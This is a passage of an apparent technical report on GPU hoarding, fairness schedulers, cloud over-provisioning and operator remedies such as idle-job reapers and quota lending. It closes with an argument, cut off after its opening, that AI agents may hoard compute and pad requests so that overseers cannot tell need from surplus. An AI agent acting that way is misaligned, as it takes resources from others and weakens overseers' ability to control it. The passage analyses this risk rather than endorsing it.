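User 1 received nothing in the first period, so the rule gives it more in the second and gives user 3 less. By the third period, user 1 has received less than user 2, so it gets most of the units and catches up.

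This trick can raise a user's total to at most 1.5 times what they would have received by being honest, and it requires knowing what everyone else will need. With several resources, the proof that users gain nothing by asking for too much holds only if every user needs every resource. Many GPU clusters don't meet that condition, because some of their jobs run almost entirely on CPUs.

### Credits for lending

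Karma, the system that Vuppalapati and colleagues built, uses credits to track who has lent and who has borrowed. Each user has a guaranteed part of their fair share, and the rest goes into a common pool. Users earn a credit when someone borrows a guaranteed unit they aren't using, and spend one for each unit they take from the pool. They also receive credits each period in return for the part of their share that isn't guaranteed. If the pool runs short, the user with the most credits goes first.

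In the six-unit example, redividing the resource every period gives one user a total of ten units and another only five, although both need the same amount on average. Karma, set to guarantee each user half of their fair share, gives all three users eight.

As with the simpler rule, users can't gain by asking for too much, and asking for too little can raise a user's total by a factor of 1.5 at most. Asking for too little is also risky, because with four users, a wrong guess about the others' future needs can leave a user with a third of what it would have received by asking for what it needed. Users who plan together can at most double what they get. Vuppalapati and colleagues proved these results only for the version that guarantees no minimum share, but a team that runs a live service would probably want a guaranteed minimum.

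Karma would also need changes to work for GPU jobs. Vuppalapati and colleagues tested it on computer memory, which a system can reassign every few moments, but taking GPUs from a training job means stopping the job. They also assume that unmet demand disappears after each period, whereas a training job that doesn't get its GPUs today will still need them tomorrow. Karma also gives each new user the average number of credits, so a user who had spent most of their credits could do better by returning under a new name.

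Zahedi and Freeman want lenders to have a stronger claim to repayment than Karma gives them. They call a rule "credit fair" if it gives users who have lent capacity priority in getting it back. In their three-user example, an efficient, credit-fair rule would give the third user all three units in the last period, bringing each user's total to three.

The LendRecoup paper proves that no rule treating all users alike can be credit fair, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof at once. LendRecoup itself is not fully strategy-proof. Users can't gain in the current period by lying, but someone who plans several periods ahead might.

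An operator whose main problem is hoarding might accept that tradeoff. Under Karma, at least in the version covered by the proofs, the only false request that can benefit a user is asking for too little, which leaves capacity for others in the meantime. This can still do harm, as when user 3 lost two units in the example above, but it doesn't leave GPUs idle.

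## Over-provisioned instances and unused commitments in cloud accounts

A team can often hold idle GPUs in its company's own cluster for free, but a cloud provider charges for every hour. Many cloud customers are still slow to get rid of idle machines, mainly because the person who could shut a machine down is rarely the one who pays for it.

### Why people keep paying for idle machines

An engineer setting up a new service has to guess how large a machine it needs. The engineer may be blamed if the machine is too small and the service crashes, but may never see the extra cost to the company if it is too large. Cast AI found in its 2026 study of Kubernetes clusters that teams request extra capacity to avoid crashes, and that the cost is "invisible to the team responsible".

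The padding also tends to spread. People rarely revisit a request after launch, and they copy it into new services through shared templates. Many clusters also use an autoscaler, a program that adds machines when jobs need more room. It responds to what jobs request rather than what they use, so padding causes it to rent more machines.

Few companies check whether their spending on AI infrastructure pays off. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed 102 people in September who worked at or consulted for organizations with at least 100 employees. Only 10% had a finance-reviewed figure for the return on their AI infrastructure, and 37% couldn't yet quantify it at all. While an outage gets noticed within minutes, nobody at most of these companies would have to answer for an idle GPU.

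Giving up a GPU is also risky for the person who does it. The IT services firm Talentica writes in a blog post that staff know how long they might wait to get capacity back, and that "no one wants to take the blame for releasing an allocation". This is opinion, but the market in early 2026 gave people good reason to worry. AWS raised the price of reserved blocks of H200 GPUs by 15% in January. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a run on GPUs and a 40% rise in rental prices for the older H100. A team that released an H100 that spring might have had to pay much more for a replacement, or might not have found one.

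### Five ways to hold too much

**An oversized instance** is the simplest form of over-provisioning, and it is hard to spot because it is doing real work. ALLEN Digital, an online learning company, ran seven AI models on GPU machines around the clock, although students sent questions only intermittently. According to Cast AI, whose software the company used, putting several models on each GPU and moving to smaller machines cut its costs by more than 70%. ALLEN Digital also left Amazon SageMaker, a managed service with its own prices, so better use of the GPUs may not explain the whole saving.

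Extra capacity doesn't always make programs more reliable. In one cluster that Cast AI describes, programs ran out of memory and crashed 40 to 50 times per measurement interval despite generous over-provisioning. Some programs had far more memory than they needed while others had too little.

A forgotten instance does no work. *Stop wasting GPU allocation in Kubernetes with GPU-pruner* (Uddin, 2026) describes GPUs that stay allocated for days with almost no activity.

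Some of these machines are left running on purpose. In *When is it better to purchase an On-Demand Capacity Reservation*, a question on AWS's user forum, a customer wants to be sure of having a machine at a particular time. The customer could reserve one or start one early and leave it running, and notes that both cost the same. Someone reading the bill couldn't tell a machine started early from a forgotten one.

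**An unused capacity reservation** is easier to find, because AWS lists it on the bill as "unused reservation", but finding someone to take responsibility for it can be harder. The owner of a shared reservation can pass the charge for the unused part to another account only if that account accepts it, and few teams would agree.

A company with an unfilled term commitment may have no idle machines but still pay for hours it doesn't use. An engineer at ShareChat, a social media company, told Cast AI that ShareChat had wasted up to 35% of what it had paid for under some commitments. One difficulty was that traffic was much lower at night.

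Wasting 35% can still be cheaper than having no commitment. If *d* is the discount and *u* is the share of the committed hours that the company uses, the commitment saves money as long as:

1 − *d* < *u*

With a 40% discount, the company pays 60% of the normal price for all the hours it commits to, whether or not it uses them, so it saves money if it uses more than 60% of them. At 65%, the level in ShareChat's worst cases, it would still save a little. A company that always uses its full commitment has probably committed to too little.

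Holding a higher service quota is free, so a team that expects to grow can sensibly request one months early. The main danger is that a higher quota allows more expensive mistakes. AWS lets an account reserve as many machines as its quota permits, minus those already running, so a low quota also limits how many someone can reserve by accident.

### What one badly used week costs

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a machine with 72 NVIDIA B200 GPUs at $761.904 an hour, or $10.582 per GPU. This was the rate before a price update due in October 2026.

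Suppose a team books this machine for a week to train a model, at a cost of about $128,000 for the 168 hours. The training data arrives two days late, so all 72 GPUs sit idle for 48 hours. The job then turns out to need only 54 GPUs, so the other 18 sit idle for the remaining 120 hours.

| Idle capacity | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs for 48 hours | 3,456 | $36,571 |
| 18 GPUs for 120 hours | 2,160 | $22,857 |
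| Total | 5,616 | $59,428 |

The team wasted 46% of its money, and each GPU-hour it used cost $19.75 instead of $10.58. The bill did not change during the week, however, because the company had paid in full when it booked.

The team may have had little reason to avoid the 18 extra GPUs. AWS also rents B200s in machines of eight, at $12.355 per GPU per hour from July, according to the Miami Herald. Seven of those would provide 56 GPUs for about $692 an hour. The larger machine has 16 more GPUs and costs only $70 more an hour, which a cautious engineer could easily justify.

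Suppose the team had an ordinary reservation that it could cancel at any time, at the same hourly rate. Giving up the machine for the first two days would save $36,571, but another customer might take it. If losing the machine would cost the company $200,000 in delays, the team should keep it whenever the chance of losing it is above about 18%. In the shortage of spring 2026, many teams could reasonably have estimated a higher chance.

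### What the 2026 figures measured

In VentureBeat's September survey, 81% of enterprises running AI in production reported that the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time. That figure is based on at most 102 answers, the survey's total number of respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The result has been steady from month to month, though. *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives pooled results from VentureBeat's July, August and September surveys. Of the 385 respondents, 79% reported GPU utilization under half, with monthly figures between 77% and 81%. Three similar results make a fluke unlikely, but they don't rule out a bias that all three surveys share.

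Of the companies whose GPUs were idle at least half the time, 70% planned to add, expand or replace an AI platform within a year. According to the article, this is because many companies bought GPUs in a panic during the shortage, while their staff preferred the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those models run on the providers' hardware, so a company's use of AI can grow quickly without using any of its own GPUs. Among the companies with both idle GPUs and buying plans, 90% were considering public clouds and model providers, and only 8% were considering a larger cluster of their own. Some of the new platforms may also be replacements, and some of the idle GPUs may be deliberate spare capacity.

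Cast AI measured GPU utilization directly, rather than surveying users, and found an average of 5% in Kubernetes clusters on AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, with GPU data running to April 2026. Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*, puts the sample at 23,000 clusters. Utilization did not differ significantly between the three providers. The best example was a cluster of 136 H200 GPUs that sustained 49%. Utilization also varied widely within the day and between weekdays and weekends, which suggests that companies size their clusters for peak demand.

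Cast AI sells software that automates this kind of saving, and its announcement of the report overstates the data. Cast AI (2026) quotes its president, Laurent Gil, as saying that "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing" and that automation is "the only rational response". An average utilization of 5% doesn't show that 95% of capacity is idle, because lightly used GPUs also lower the average.

The word "utilization" also changes meaning within the report. Cast AI describes a cluster where GPU utilization rose from about 100% to between 200% and 300% after the customer turned on GPU sharing. Since a GPU can't be more than 100% busy, that figure is apparently the ratio of GPUs requested by jobs to GPUs that physically existed, which is closer to a measure of allocation.

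ClearML, which sells software for running AI workloads, surveyed enterprise IT leaders about their plans for 2025 and 2026. According to AM 590 The Answer, 53% named cost control as their main challenge in managing workloads, yet 31% still assigned work to particular GPUs by hand. A GPU assigned by hand can easily stay with its holder after the work is done, because somebody has to remember to take it back.

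### Why these figures look worse than the cluster traces

Most of the cluster traces described earlier suggest less idleness than this, but few of the numbers measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | Companies reporting that their GPUs are idle at least half the time | VentureBeat, 2026 |
| 5% | Average measured GPU utilization | Cast AI, 2025–2026 |
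| 81% | Share of time that reserved GPUs were idle | Adobe notebooks, 2021 |
| 29% | Average compute utilization across all GPUs | Princeton, 2024 |
| 52% | Average utilization of GPUs that had a job | Microsoft's Philly, 2017 |
| 10–35% | GPUs that had no job | SenseTime's Helios, 2020 |

The two 81% figures match by coincidence. Adobe's is a share of GPU time, while VentureBeat's is a share of companies, which is a poor guide to how many GPUs are idle. If 81 companies each left all ten of their GPUs idle and 19 companies each kept all 1,000 of theirs busy, 81% of the companies would have idle GPUs, but only 4% of the GPUs would be idle.

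VentureBeat's respondents may also have been guessing. NVIDIA's *Get Real-Time Visibility into GPU Usage Across Kubernetes Clusters* describes platform teams that mostly don't know who is using their GPUs or whether the programs holding them are idle. Guesses could be too high or too low, though people who have just seen a large bill may tend to guess high.

Cast AI avoids that problem because it took its measurements before customers turned on its automation. But its sample is unusual, since a company that connects its clusters to a cost-cutting product may already suspect that it is wasting money. The published traces probably have the opposite bias, because they come largely from organizations with specialists who build schedulers and had often been working on utilization for years.

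Utilization also depends on the type of work. On Alibaba's large cluster, models serving live requests had a median SM utilization very close to Cast AI's average, even though Alibaba fills gaps with low-priority jobs. A figure of around 5% is therefore believable for a company that mostly serves models, even one that works hard to prevent idle reservations.

A small cloud account also has fewer users to keep its GPUs busy than a big cluster does. When a job ends at Princeton, dozens of others may be waiting for its GPU, while a company with eight rented GPUs and two projects may have nothing else to run. The company's GPUs would be idle more of the time, but no colleague would be waiting to use them.

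### Renting out the surplus

An idle GPU is easiest to put to use elsewhere in the same company. An industry executive told TechNewsWorld that teams often wait for GPUs without knowing that their own clusters have spare ones. Stevens (2026), in *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*, reports much the same from ScaleOps, another company that sells optimization software. If nobody inside the company wants the GPUs, the company can try to rent them out.

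By December 2026, some AI developers were renting out servers they didn't need. The Information reported this in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, based on conversations with brokers who arrange GPU deals. According to McKay's (2026) summary, *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, one broker said that a well-known AI startup had begun reselling computing capacity, even though its main business brings in tens of millions of dollars a month. Another expected AI companies to rent out their GPUs between training runs. These are secondhand accounts of a few companies, and they don't show how much capacity is for sale.

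The evidence on prices is mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, and McKay adds that prices for multi-year rental contracts have fallen considerably. But several indexes of GPU rental prices have held fairly steady. These indexes rely mostly on smaller, specialized cloud companies, so they may not reflect a change at the largest providers. GPUs may also still be in demand, with some companies holding too many. Either way, a startup that signed a long contract during the spring shortage may now be paying more than the capacity would currently rent for.

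The largest deals show how much a market can help when one company has surplus capacity and another is short of it. In May 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which had merged with SpaceX, agreed to provide capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic had been so short of capacity that it counted peak-hour use more heavily against its subscribers' limits (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). Google also made a deal with xAI.

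Ordinary cloud customers have fewer options. A company can share an AWS capacity reservation with other accounts but can't transfer it to them. *云厂商转售闲置云已经不再容易* (李, 2026), a Chinese trade column on reselling idle cloud capacity, describes a customer who had bought too many reserved instances for AI training and was paying thousands of dollars a month for the unused portion. The customer had previously sold surplus instances on AWS's official marketplace and expected to do so again. According to the column, AWS effectively closed that route in January 2024, though this may overstate the change. The customer also considered exchanging the instances, selling through an outside broker and making better use of them internally, but none of these fully solved the problem.

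Once a company has signed a contract for a GPU, it has to pay even if the GPU sits idle. But if it can resell the GPU for $3 an hour, keeping it means giving up $3 an hour. In the reservation model described earlier, a team that pays nothing for idle GPUs holds all 100. If it could rent out any of them in advance for $3 an hour, it would keep one only if it expected that GPU to save it at least $3. Since a shortage costs $9 per GPU, the team would keep only the 67 GPUs it had at least a one-in-three chance of needing and rent out the other 33.

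A team inside a company usually can't make that trade with its quota. If the language team has a quota of 48 GPUs and needs 36, it gets nothing for giving up the other 12, and it may have trouble getting them back. Alibaba's rebate for GPUs that users put on Standby is similar to a sale, but users give up the GPUs only temporarily and Alibaba sets the terms.

Companies have a good reason not to let teams sell quota outright. A team typically gets its quota by telling the company what it needs, so if it could sell whatever it didn't use, it would profit by overstating its needs. A startup that rents out surplus servers gains nothing by having too many, because it has paid for them.

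## How operators lend out and take back idle GPUs

If teams can't sell the GPUs they don't need, the operator has to find another way to get them used. It can end jobs that leave their GPUs idle, lend idle GPUs out until the owner wants them, give available GPUs to the team furthest below its entitlement, or have a central group decide which projects get GPUs. All four approaches recover some capacity, but users can exploit each of them.

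### Ending idle jobs

NVIDIA's internal GPU platform supports thousands of users and hundreds of project accounts, according to a talk summary from @Scale, an engineering conference series. That is too many to check by hand, so the company looks for idle jobs automatically.

In a post on its developer blog, NVIDIA counts as waste any GPU on its research clusters that falls short of its potential. Little of this waste comes from broken hardware or from healthy GPUs with no job. Jobs that use their GPUs inefficiently are a frequent problem, and jobs that hold GPUs without using them are a moderate one.

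The company counts only those unused GPUs as idle waste. A job counts as idle after an hour of continuous GPU inactivity. Shorter gaps don't count, because a healthy job may pause to download software, load data or save a checkpoint. The company measures activity with the same kind of utilization figure that nvidia-smi gives, so a program that uses a tiny part of the chip counts as active.

NVIDIA found that GPUs sat idle for several reasons. Some jobs processed data only on CPUs, some had stalled while appearing to run, and some were interactive sessions that people had left open. Others had requested a whole machine but used only some of its GPUs.

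The engineers built three tools in response. One, the "reaper", ends jobs that have been idle for too long and returns their GPUs to the pool. Users can adjust the idle-time limit for their own jobs, so a researcher whose program spends 90 minutes preparing data can keep it running. Someone who just wants to keep an idle GPU could do the same, but NVIDIA logs the settings users choose, which makes this easier to spot than a busy-loop.

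A second tool checks for configuration mistakes, such as requesting every GPU in a machine and using only a few. NVIDIA's clusters also limit how long a job can run, so users had been submitting long chains of follow-on jobs in advance and leaving them in the queue after they stopped needing them. A third tool finds and cancels these jobs.

Waste fell from about 5.5% to about 1%. If those are shares of GPU time, the drop would free the equivalent of 45 GPUs in a cluster of 1,000. Some of the gain may have come without ending any jobs, because NVIDIA also gave researchers a portal showing their own GPU use and credits it with changing their behavior. The company doesn't report how much each tool contributed. Some users might also have started running filler work to keep the reaper from ending their jobs, which would lower measured waste without freeing any GPUs, though NVIDIA doesn't mention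 any cases.

Even before these changes, NVIDIA's idle share was much closer to Princeton's 2.82% than to the 81% on Adobe's notebook platform. A reaper could recover far more idle capacity at a company like Adobe, but would also interrupt many more people.

The University of Florida has a stricter rule for its HiPerGator cluster. An automated system ends a job if any of its GPUs stays at 0% utilization for an hour, even if the others are busy. This gives users a strong reason not to request more GPUs than they need.

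Users have to adapt their work to the rule. Suppose a job trains a model on eight GPUs for two hours, analyzes the results on CPUs for three hours, and then trains for another two. The system would end the job one hour into the analysis. Florida suggests splitting such work into a chain of separate jobs, which here would free 24 GPU-hours during the analysis. But the last job would have to wait for GPUs again, and on a busy cluster the wait could be longer than the analysis.

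Some work doesn't fit the rule. The University of Florida tells users not to run language models on HiPerGator to serve requests that arrive at unpredictable times, and directs them to a separate service. It asks interactive users to cancel their sessions when they step away and request new ones when they return.

The university reports shorter queues and better throughput but gives no figures. It also reports that some users run fake workloads to get around the rule. Anyone it catches loses access for two weeks, and their sponsor must acknowledge the violation and take responsibility for preventing another. Repeat offenders face disciplinary referrals or, if they come from outside the university, a permanent ban.

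Florida needs these penalties because the rule is easy to evade. If the monitoring software registered it, a one-second calculation every 59 minutes could keep a GPU's utilization from staying at zero for an hour, even though the GPU would be working less than 0.03% of the time.

### Lending GPUs until the owner wants them

Runway takes a gentler approach, which lets teams keep their reservations while other people use the GPUs. Kafonek and Dorsey give an example with three teams:

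| Team | GPUs owned | GPUs in use | GPUs lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| B | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 152 | 88 | 64 |

The 64 idle GPUs go to a shared queue, which runs experiments and other work that can be interrupted. Only the shared queue can borrow, so Team A can't expand its reserved work into Team C's GPUs. Kueue, the software that manages the quotas, records which team's quota each borrowed GPU comes from. When Team C submits a job, Kueue stops enough borrowed work to free the quota that job needs.

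Without lending, the three teams would be using 58% of their GPUs. With enough work in the shared queue, all 152 could have jobs. Runway's utilization rose by more than 20 percentage points. Kafonek and Dorsey don't specify how they measured utilization, which matters because lending fills idle reservations but doesn't make code more efficient.

When a team takes back GPUs it has lent out, the borrowers lose unsaved work and the team has to wait for the handover. Suppose Team C leaves its 32 GPUs idle for ten hours and then wants them all back. The borrowers get 320 GPU-hours, but they lose 16 of them if they last saved their work half an hour before the interruption. Runway's handover takes 20 to 30 minutes, which uses up to another 16 GPU-hours. With a 30-minute handover, the net gain is 288 GPU-hours, or 90% of the idle time. If Team C had been away for only one hour, the same losses would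 have left no net gain.

In the reservation model described earlier, a team with unpredictable demand reserved 90 GPUs. It should have reserved 50, because each idle GPU cost waiting teams $9 an hour. If lending recovered 90% of that value, the cost would fall to $0.90 and the right reservation would rise to about 91, so reserving 90 would no longer be hoarding. This assumes that the borrowers' work is as valuable as the owner's and that the owner can tolerate the handover. Under those assumptions, lending can remove most of the harm of a large reservation even if the team never agrees to a smaller one.

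An owner who dislikes the half-hour delay can avoid lending. Kueue lends only quota that no job is using, so Team C could fill its reservation with jobs that do nothing. Kafonek and Dorsey don't report anyone doing this, but a team with a live service or a close deadline might be tempted. An operator who checked only the quota records would think the team was using its GPUs.

### Lending production GPUs overnight

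Runway also lends out GPUs that normally serve its customers. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) reports that demand peaks at around 9 a.m. Eastern Time and is lowest at around 8 p.m., when it can be less than half the peak. If Runway kept enough GPUs in production for the morning, many would be idle overnight, but if it kept only enough for the evening, customers would face long waits the next morning.

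At Runway, a program called a capacity controller moves machines from production to research as traffic falls and returns them before the morning peak. Each move takes 20 to 60 minutes because production and research run in separate clusters. Runway accepts this delay because the separation prevents a faulty research job from bringing down the service its customers use, and lets engineers test new drivers and other infrastructure safely.

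Because the moves are slow, the controller must return the GPUs before demand rises. It follows a schedule with five time windows, including one for the weekday peak from 8:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. Runway calculates each window's schedule from the previous seven days of traffic.

Even at peak hours, production services keep more GPUs than their average traffic requires. Suppose 100 GPUs can each handle one request per second, and 95 requests arrive per second. A two-minute burst of 110 requests per second creates a backlog of 1,200. When traffic returns to normal, the GPUs can handle only five extra requests per second, so clearing the backlog takes four minutes. If normal traffic were 100 requests per second, the backlog would never clear.

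A standard rule for deciding how much headroom to keep is:

GPUs needed ≈ average load + *b* × √(average load)

The load is the average number of GPUs that the requests would keep busy, and *b* is a safety factor. The square root comes from the way random arrivals behave. A service with 100 times the traffic has only about ten times as much random variation, so it needs less headroom in proportion to its size. With *b* set to 1 for illustration:

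| Average load | GPUs needed | Share busy on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 100 | 110 | 91% |
| 400 | 420 | 95% |

A single utilization target for every team would therefore be a mistake. If an operator required 90%, the smallest of these services would be too slow for its users, while the largest could keep more than 20 GPUs it didn't need. Operators can also use the formula to check requests. A service with an average load of 100 that asks for 115 GPUs probably wants ordinary headroom, but one that asks for 200 should have another reason, such as a large daily peak.

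Runway's controller divides a shared pool of GPUs among several models. It assigns GPUs one at a time, each to the model whose users most need it, judging by the backlog and the slowest waits. It stops when a simulation of recent traffic shows 98% of requests meeting their target. Because the calculation starts from recorded requests, a team can't get more GPUs just by predicting heavy use. However, Runway can override the forecast before a planned launch, and an optimistic team could exaggerate its expected demand then.

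Operators also have to prevent borrowers from delaying the return of GPUs. Kubernetes lets a job's owner limit how many of its parts can be down at once, which protects the job during routine maintenance. On a borrowed machine, that protection could keep a training job running after production needed the GPUs. Runway's system therefore deletes borrowed jobs by force. Each research team's reserved quota stays on machines that are never reassigned, so the deletions affect only jobs whose owners have accepted the risk of interruption.

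Researchers still have to wait when their jobs stop and go back in the queue, although Dorsey and Kafonek write that "there is no tradeoff" because production now uses fewer GPUs and customers wait less. Their post doesn't include the total GPU time lent. Its most concrete example is a night when an entire block of production machines went to research.

### Giving priority to teams that are short

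Operators also need a rule for whose GPUs to return first when several owners want them back. *DeepShare*, the September 2026 paper on a university cluster with 219 GPUs, proposes basing the order on how much of its entitlement each team is receiving.

The university had divided the cluster into 12 parts with fixed monthly quotas. Over one week, compute utilization averaged 19.8%, even though quota limits kept jobs waiting. Groups submitted most of their work in bursts from 10 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. They used up their quotas, then left the GPUs idle until the next burst, and the monthly quotas couldn't adjust to these hourly changes in demand.

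DeepShare lets teams borrow idle quota for "best-effort" jobs, which the scheduler can stop. Jobs within a team's own quota are "guaranteed", and the scheduler never stops them to make room for others. The scheduler first serves the team with the lowest score. A team's score is the number of guaranteed GPUs it holds divided by the smaller of its quota and its current demand.

A team with a quota of 32 that needs eight GPUs and has eight scores 1 if it is honest, but it can lower its score by claiming to need more:

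| Claimed need | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the truth) | 8 ÷ 8 | 1 |
| 16 | 8 ÷ 16 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 8 ÷ 32 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 8 ÷ 32 | 0.25 |

The team gets no more priority by claiming 100 GPUs than by claiming 32, but claiming 32 instead of eight moves it from the back of the line toward the front. To do this, the team would have to submit guaranteed jobs it doesn't need. Once those jobs started, DeepShare wouldn't stop them to serve anyone else. The formula therefore prevents teams from gaining priority by claiming more than their quotas, but they can still fill their quotas with false demand.

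DeepShare also makes a large quota more valuable. By default, a team's best-effort jobs can use up to twice its quota, so a team with a quota of 32 GPUs could borrow another 64, while a team with 16 could borrow only 32. This would give teams a new reason to exaggerate their needs when the university next sets its quotas.

The scheduler updates the scores every 50 milliseconds. Each new score is 30% the latest reading and 70% the previous score, so a brief dip has little effect, but a lasting shortage is almost fully reflected within about a third of a second. When the scheduler has to stop best-effort jobs, it tends to choose those with a long time left to run and few earlier interruptions, whereas Alibaba's GFS chooses those that would lose the least work.

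Most of the evidence for DeepShare comes from simulations. The larger simulation used 23,859 jobs from 2020, recorded on one of SenseTime's Helios clusters. GPU utilization averaged 70.58% under DeepShare, compared with 54.52% under the best competing scheduler and about 40% under first-come, first-served. The average wait was 18 minutes, compared with 33 under the best competitor. The log had no suitable quotas, so the researchers invented them, assigning users to 12 artificial teams.

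Another simulation used 3,200 jobs from the university's cluster. On the real cluster, teams got an average of 75% of their guaranteed share, and jobs waited an average of 74 minutes. In the simulation, DeepShare gave teams their full share, and the average wait was 19 minutes. However, the real cluster used first-come, first-served scheduling, and simulating that method produced a wait of about 27 hours, not 74 minutes. The simulation must have differed from the real cluster in some important way, perhaps by enforcing quotas more strictly, so the improvement over the real cluster is uncertain.

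The researchers also ran 50 jobs on a real cluster of 16 A100 GPUs. Lending alone cut the average wait from 705 seconds under fixed quotas to 444. When both systems could also run two jobs on one GPU, the average wait was 691 seconds under fixed quotas and 233 under DeepShare. Teams received at least 95% of their guaranteed share 93% of the time. These results are more convincing than the simulations, but the baseline run took only about 74 minutes, far too short to see how people would change their requests.

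In a further test, the researchers removed the score from all of the scheduler's decisions. Utilization stayed about the same or rose slightly, but teams received nearly all of their guaranteed share only about 66% of the time, down from about 92%. So lending and GPU sharing fill the idle capacity, while the score protects the teams that lent it.

### Reviewing projects centrally

Amazon's Project Greenland replaces some of these automatic rules with a judgment about what the work is worth. A job advertisement for the team, Amazon's *Senior Technical Program Manager, GenAI/ML GPU Orchestration Service, Alloy Greenland*, reports that 15% to 30% of capacity across GPU allocations was idle. It attributes this to giving each team its own supply, which sat unused when seasonal demand fell or work finished sooner than expected. The advertisement doesn't define "idle", and a team that is recruiting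 has a reason to make its problem sound large, though the figure is modest compared with those for other clusters.

The retail unit was short of GPUs around that time. DatacenterDynamics, summarizing a Business Insider report on internal documents, reports that it lacked more than 1,000 P5 instances throughout the second half of 2024. Each instance has eight H100s, so the unit needed more than 8,000 additional GPUs.

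Since 2025, all of Amazon's internal GPU requests have had to go through Greenland. Amazon ranks projects on factors such as the expected financial benefit per GPU and how complete their data is. A project must be approved, be ready to start, and have a timeline for its benefits. Amazon can recall GPUs from an approved project if a more valuable one comes along.

The readiness requirement should discourage teams from collecting GPUs weeks before they need them. But ranking by expected benefit rewards optimistic forecasts. Suppose one team expects to earn $12 million with 100 GPUs, or $120,000 per GPU, and another expects $5 million with 50, or $100,000 per GPU. The second team could move ahead by raising its forecast to $6.5 million. It could also keep its $5 million forecast but request only 40 GPUs, which raises its figure to $125,000 per GPU, and then request the other ten later.

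Reviewers would find such forecasts hard to check, because even the benefits of finished projects can be unclear. Amazon estimated in 2024 that its AI investments had "indirectly" contributed $2.5 billion. Exploratory research may suffer most, since nobody can say what it will earn. But running a busy-loop would do little to improve a project's expected return.

An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the GPU shortage was over and credited the capacity AWS had added. Greenland may also have helped, but it isn't clear how much difference the reviews made.

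By 2026, Amazon was rationing computing again, this time at AWS. *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) relayed a report by The Information that AWS had met with engineers in May and told them to cut their CPU use so that customers would have enough. Engineers said they were waiting days for machines they used to get within hours.

Wallstreetcn's *New Trend in Agentic AI* (2026), another account of the same report, adds that the instruction covered AI chips. AWS gave teams deadlines later in the year for reducing their usage, and engineers were shutting down idle development machines so that customers could rent them. AWS said that it was still meeting the great majority of internal and external demand, that working with teams on efficient use was normal, and that the current memory shortage had not changed its guidance to employees.

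AWS has a clear financial reason to look for idle machines. In November, InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had described the large blocks of capacity that customers commit to as largely sold out through 2027, and that part of 2028 was already allocated. With demand that strong, AWS could probably rent out many of the machines its engineers give up.

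Engineers have different incentives. If a replacement takes days to arrive, an engineer has good reason to keep a machine that might be useful next week. Deadlines for reducing usage can make this worse, depending on how the company sets the targets, which the reports don't describe. If every team has to cut its machines by 20%, a team with 100 machines, 20 of them idle, can comply without losing any work. A team that uses all 100 has to stop some of its work, so it would have good reason to keep 20 idle machines before the next round of cuts.

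Central decisions can also cause resentment. According to Wallstreetcn, Google created a committee of senior executives to divide computing capacity among its cloud, research and consumer businesses, but a prominent AI researcher still resigned in summer 2026 over access to it.

### How the remedies affect the motive to hoard

A team that can get its GPUs back quickly has little reason to keep them while they are idle. Ending idle jobs doesn't help teams get GPUs back faster, so the operator has to rely on penalties, which have to be severe if the queue is long.

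Suppose a user on a cluster with Florida's penalty has no work for a GPU tonight but will need it tomorrow. Releasing it means waiting in the queue, while faking activity risks a two-week suspension, which is 336 hours. If the user cares only about lost time, faking pays when:

chance of being caught < hours needed to get the GPU back ÷ 336

| Time to get the GPU back | Faking pays if the chance of being caught is below |
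|---|---|
| 2 days | 14% |
| 8 hours | 2.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.15% |

Most users probably wouldn't cheat even if they stood to gain, and those who might would also have to consider their reputation and their sponsor's reaction. But judging by the table, improving the queue can deter cheating as much as improving enforcement. Cutting the wait from two days to 30 minutes deters this user as much as making detection 96 times as likely.

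Lending can make the wait that short if owners trust the operator to return their GPUs. A live service would still need to keep enough spare GPUs to last until the ones it lent came back, but it could lend the rest.

A team's incentives also depend on whether the operator takes back its idle GPUs or its right to use them. Runway lends out a team's idle GPUs but leaves the team's quota unchanged. As under DeepShare, the team loses nothing by having a quiet month, so it has no need to look busy. A rule that cut quotas for low use would reward faked activity, and the cluster could look busier without any more GPUs becoming free.

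But an operator that lends out idle GPUs still has to review quotas eventually. If Team C at Runway went six months without using its 32 GPUs, lending would keep them busy, but only with work that could stop at short notice. Another team that needed 32 guaranteed GPUs for a long training run still couldn't have them. Average utilization would be a poor basis for reviewing Team C's quota, because the borrowers' work would make the GPUs look fully used. The reviewer could instead check how often Team C had called its GPUs back and what it had run on them. A team could fake that too, but it would have to interrupt its colleagues' jobs, and they would probably question the interruptions.

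## What the human record implies for compute requests by AI agents

People are no longer the only ones requesting GPUs. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works toward a goal in a loop. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Agents can write job scripts and submit them to a scheduler, so they might develop the same habits as the teams they work for. An argument that they will goes as follows:

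1. Agents will request compute under rules similar to those for people.
2. Spare capacity will help agents reach the goals that people assign them.
3. Holding spare capacity will cost agents little.
4. Overseers will have trouble telling what an agent needs from what it has padded.
5. Therefore, agents will hoard compute, as people do.

The argument also depends on agents noticing the advantage of spare GPUs and acting on it. People often do this, but the evidence that agents do is mixed.

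### Agents in the same queue as people

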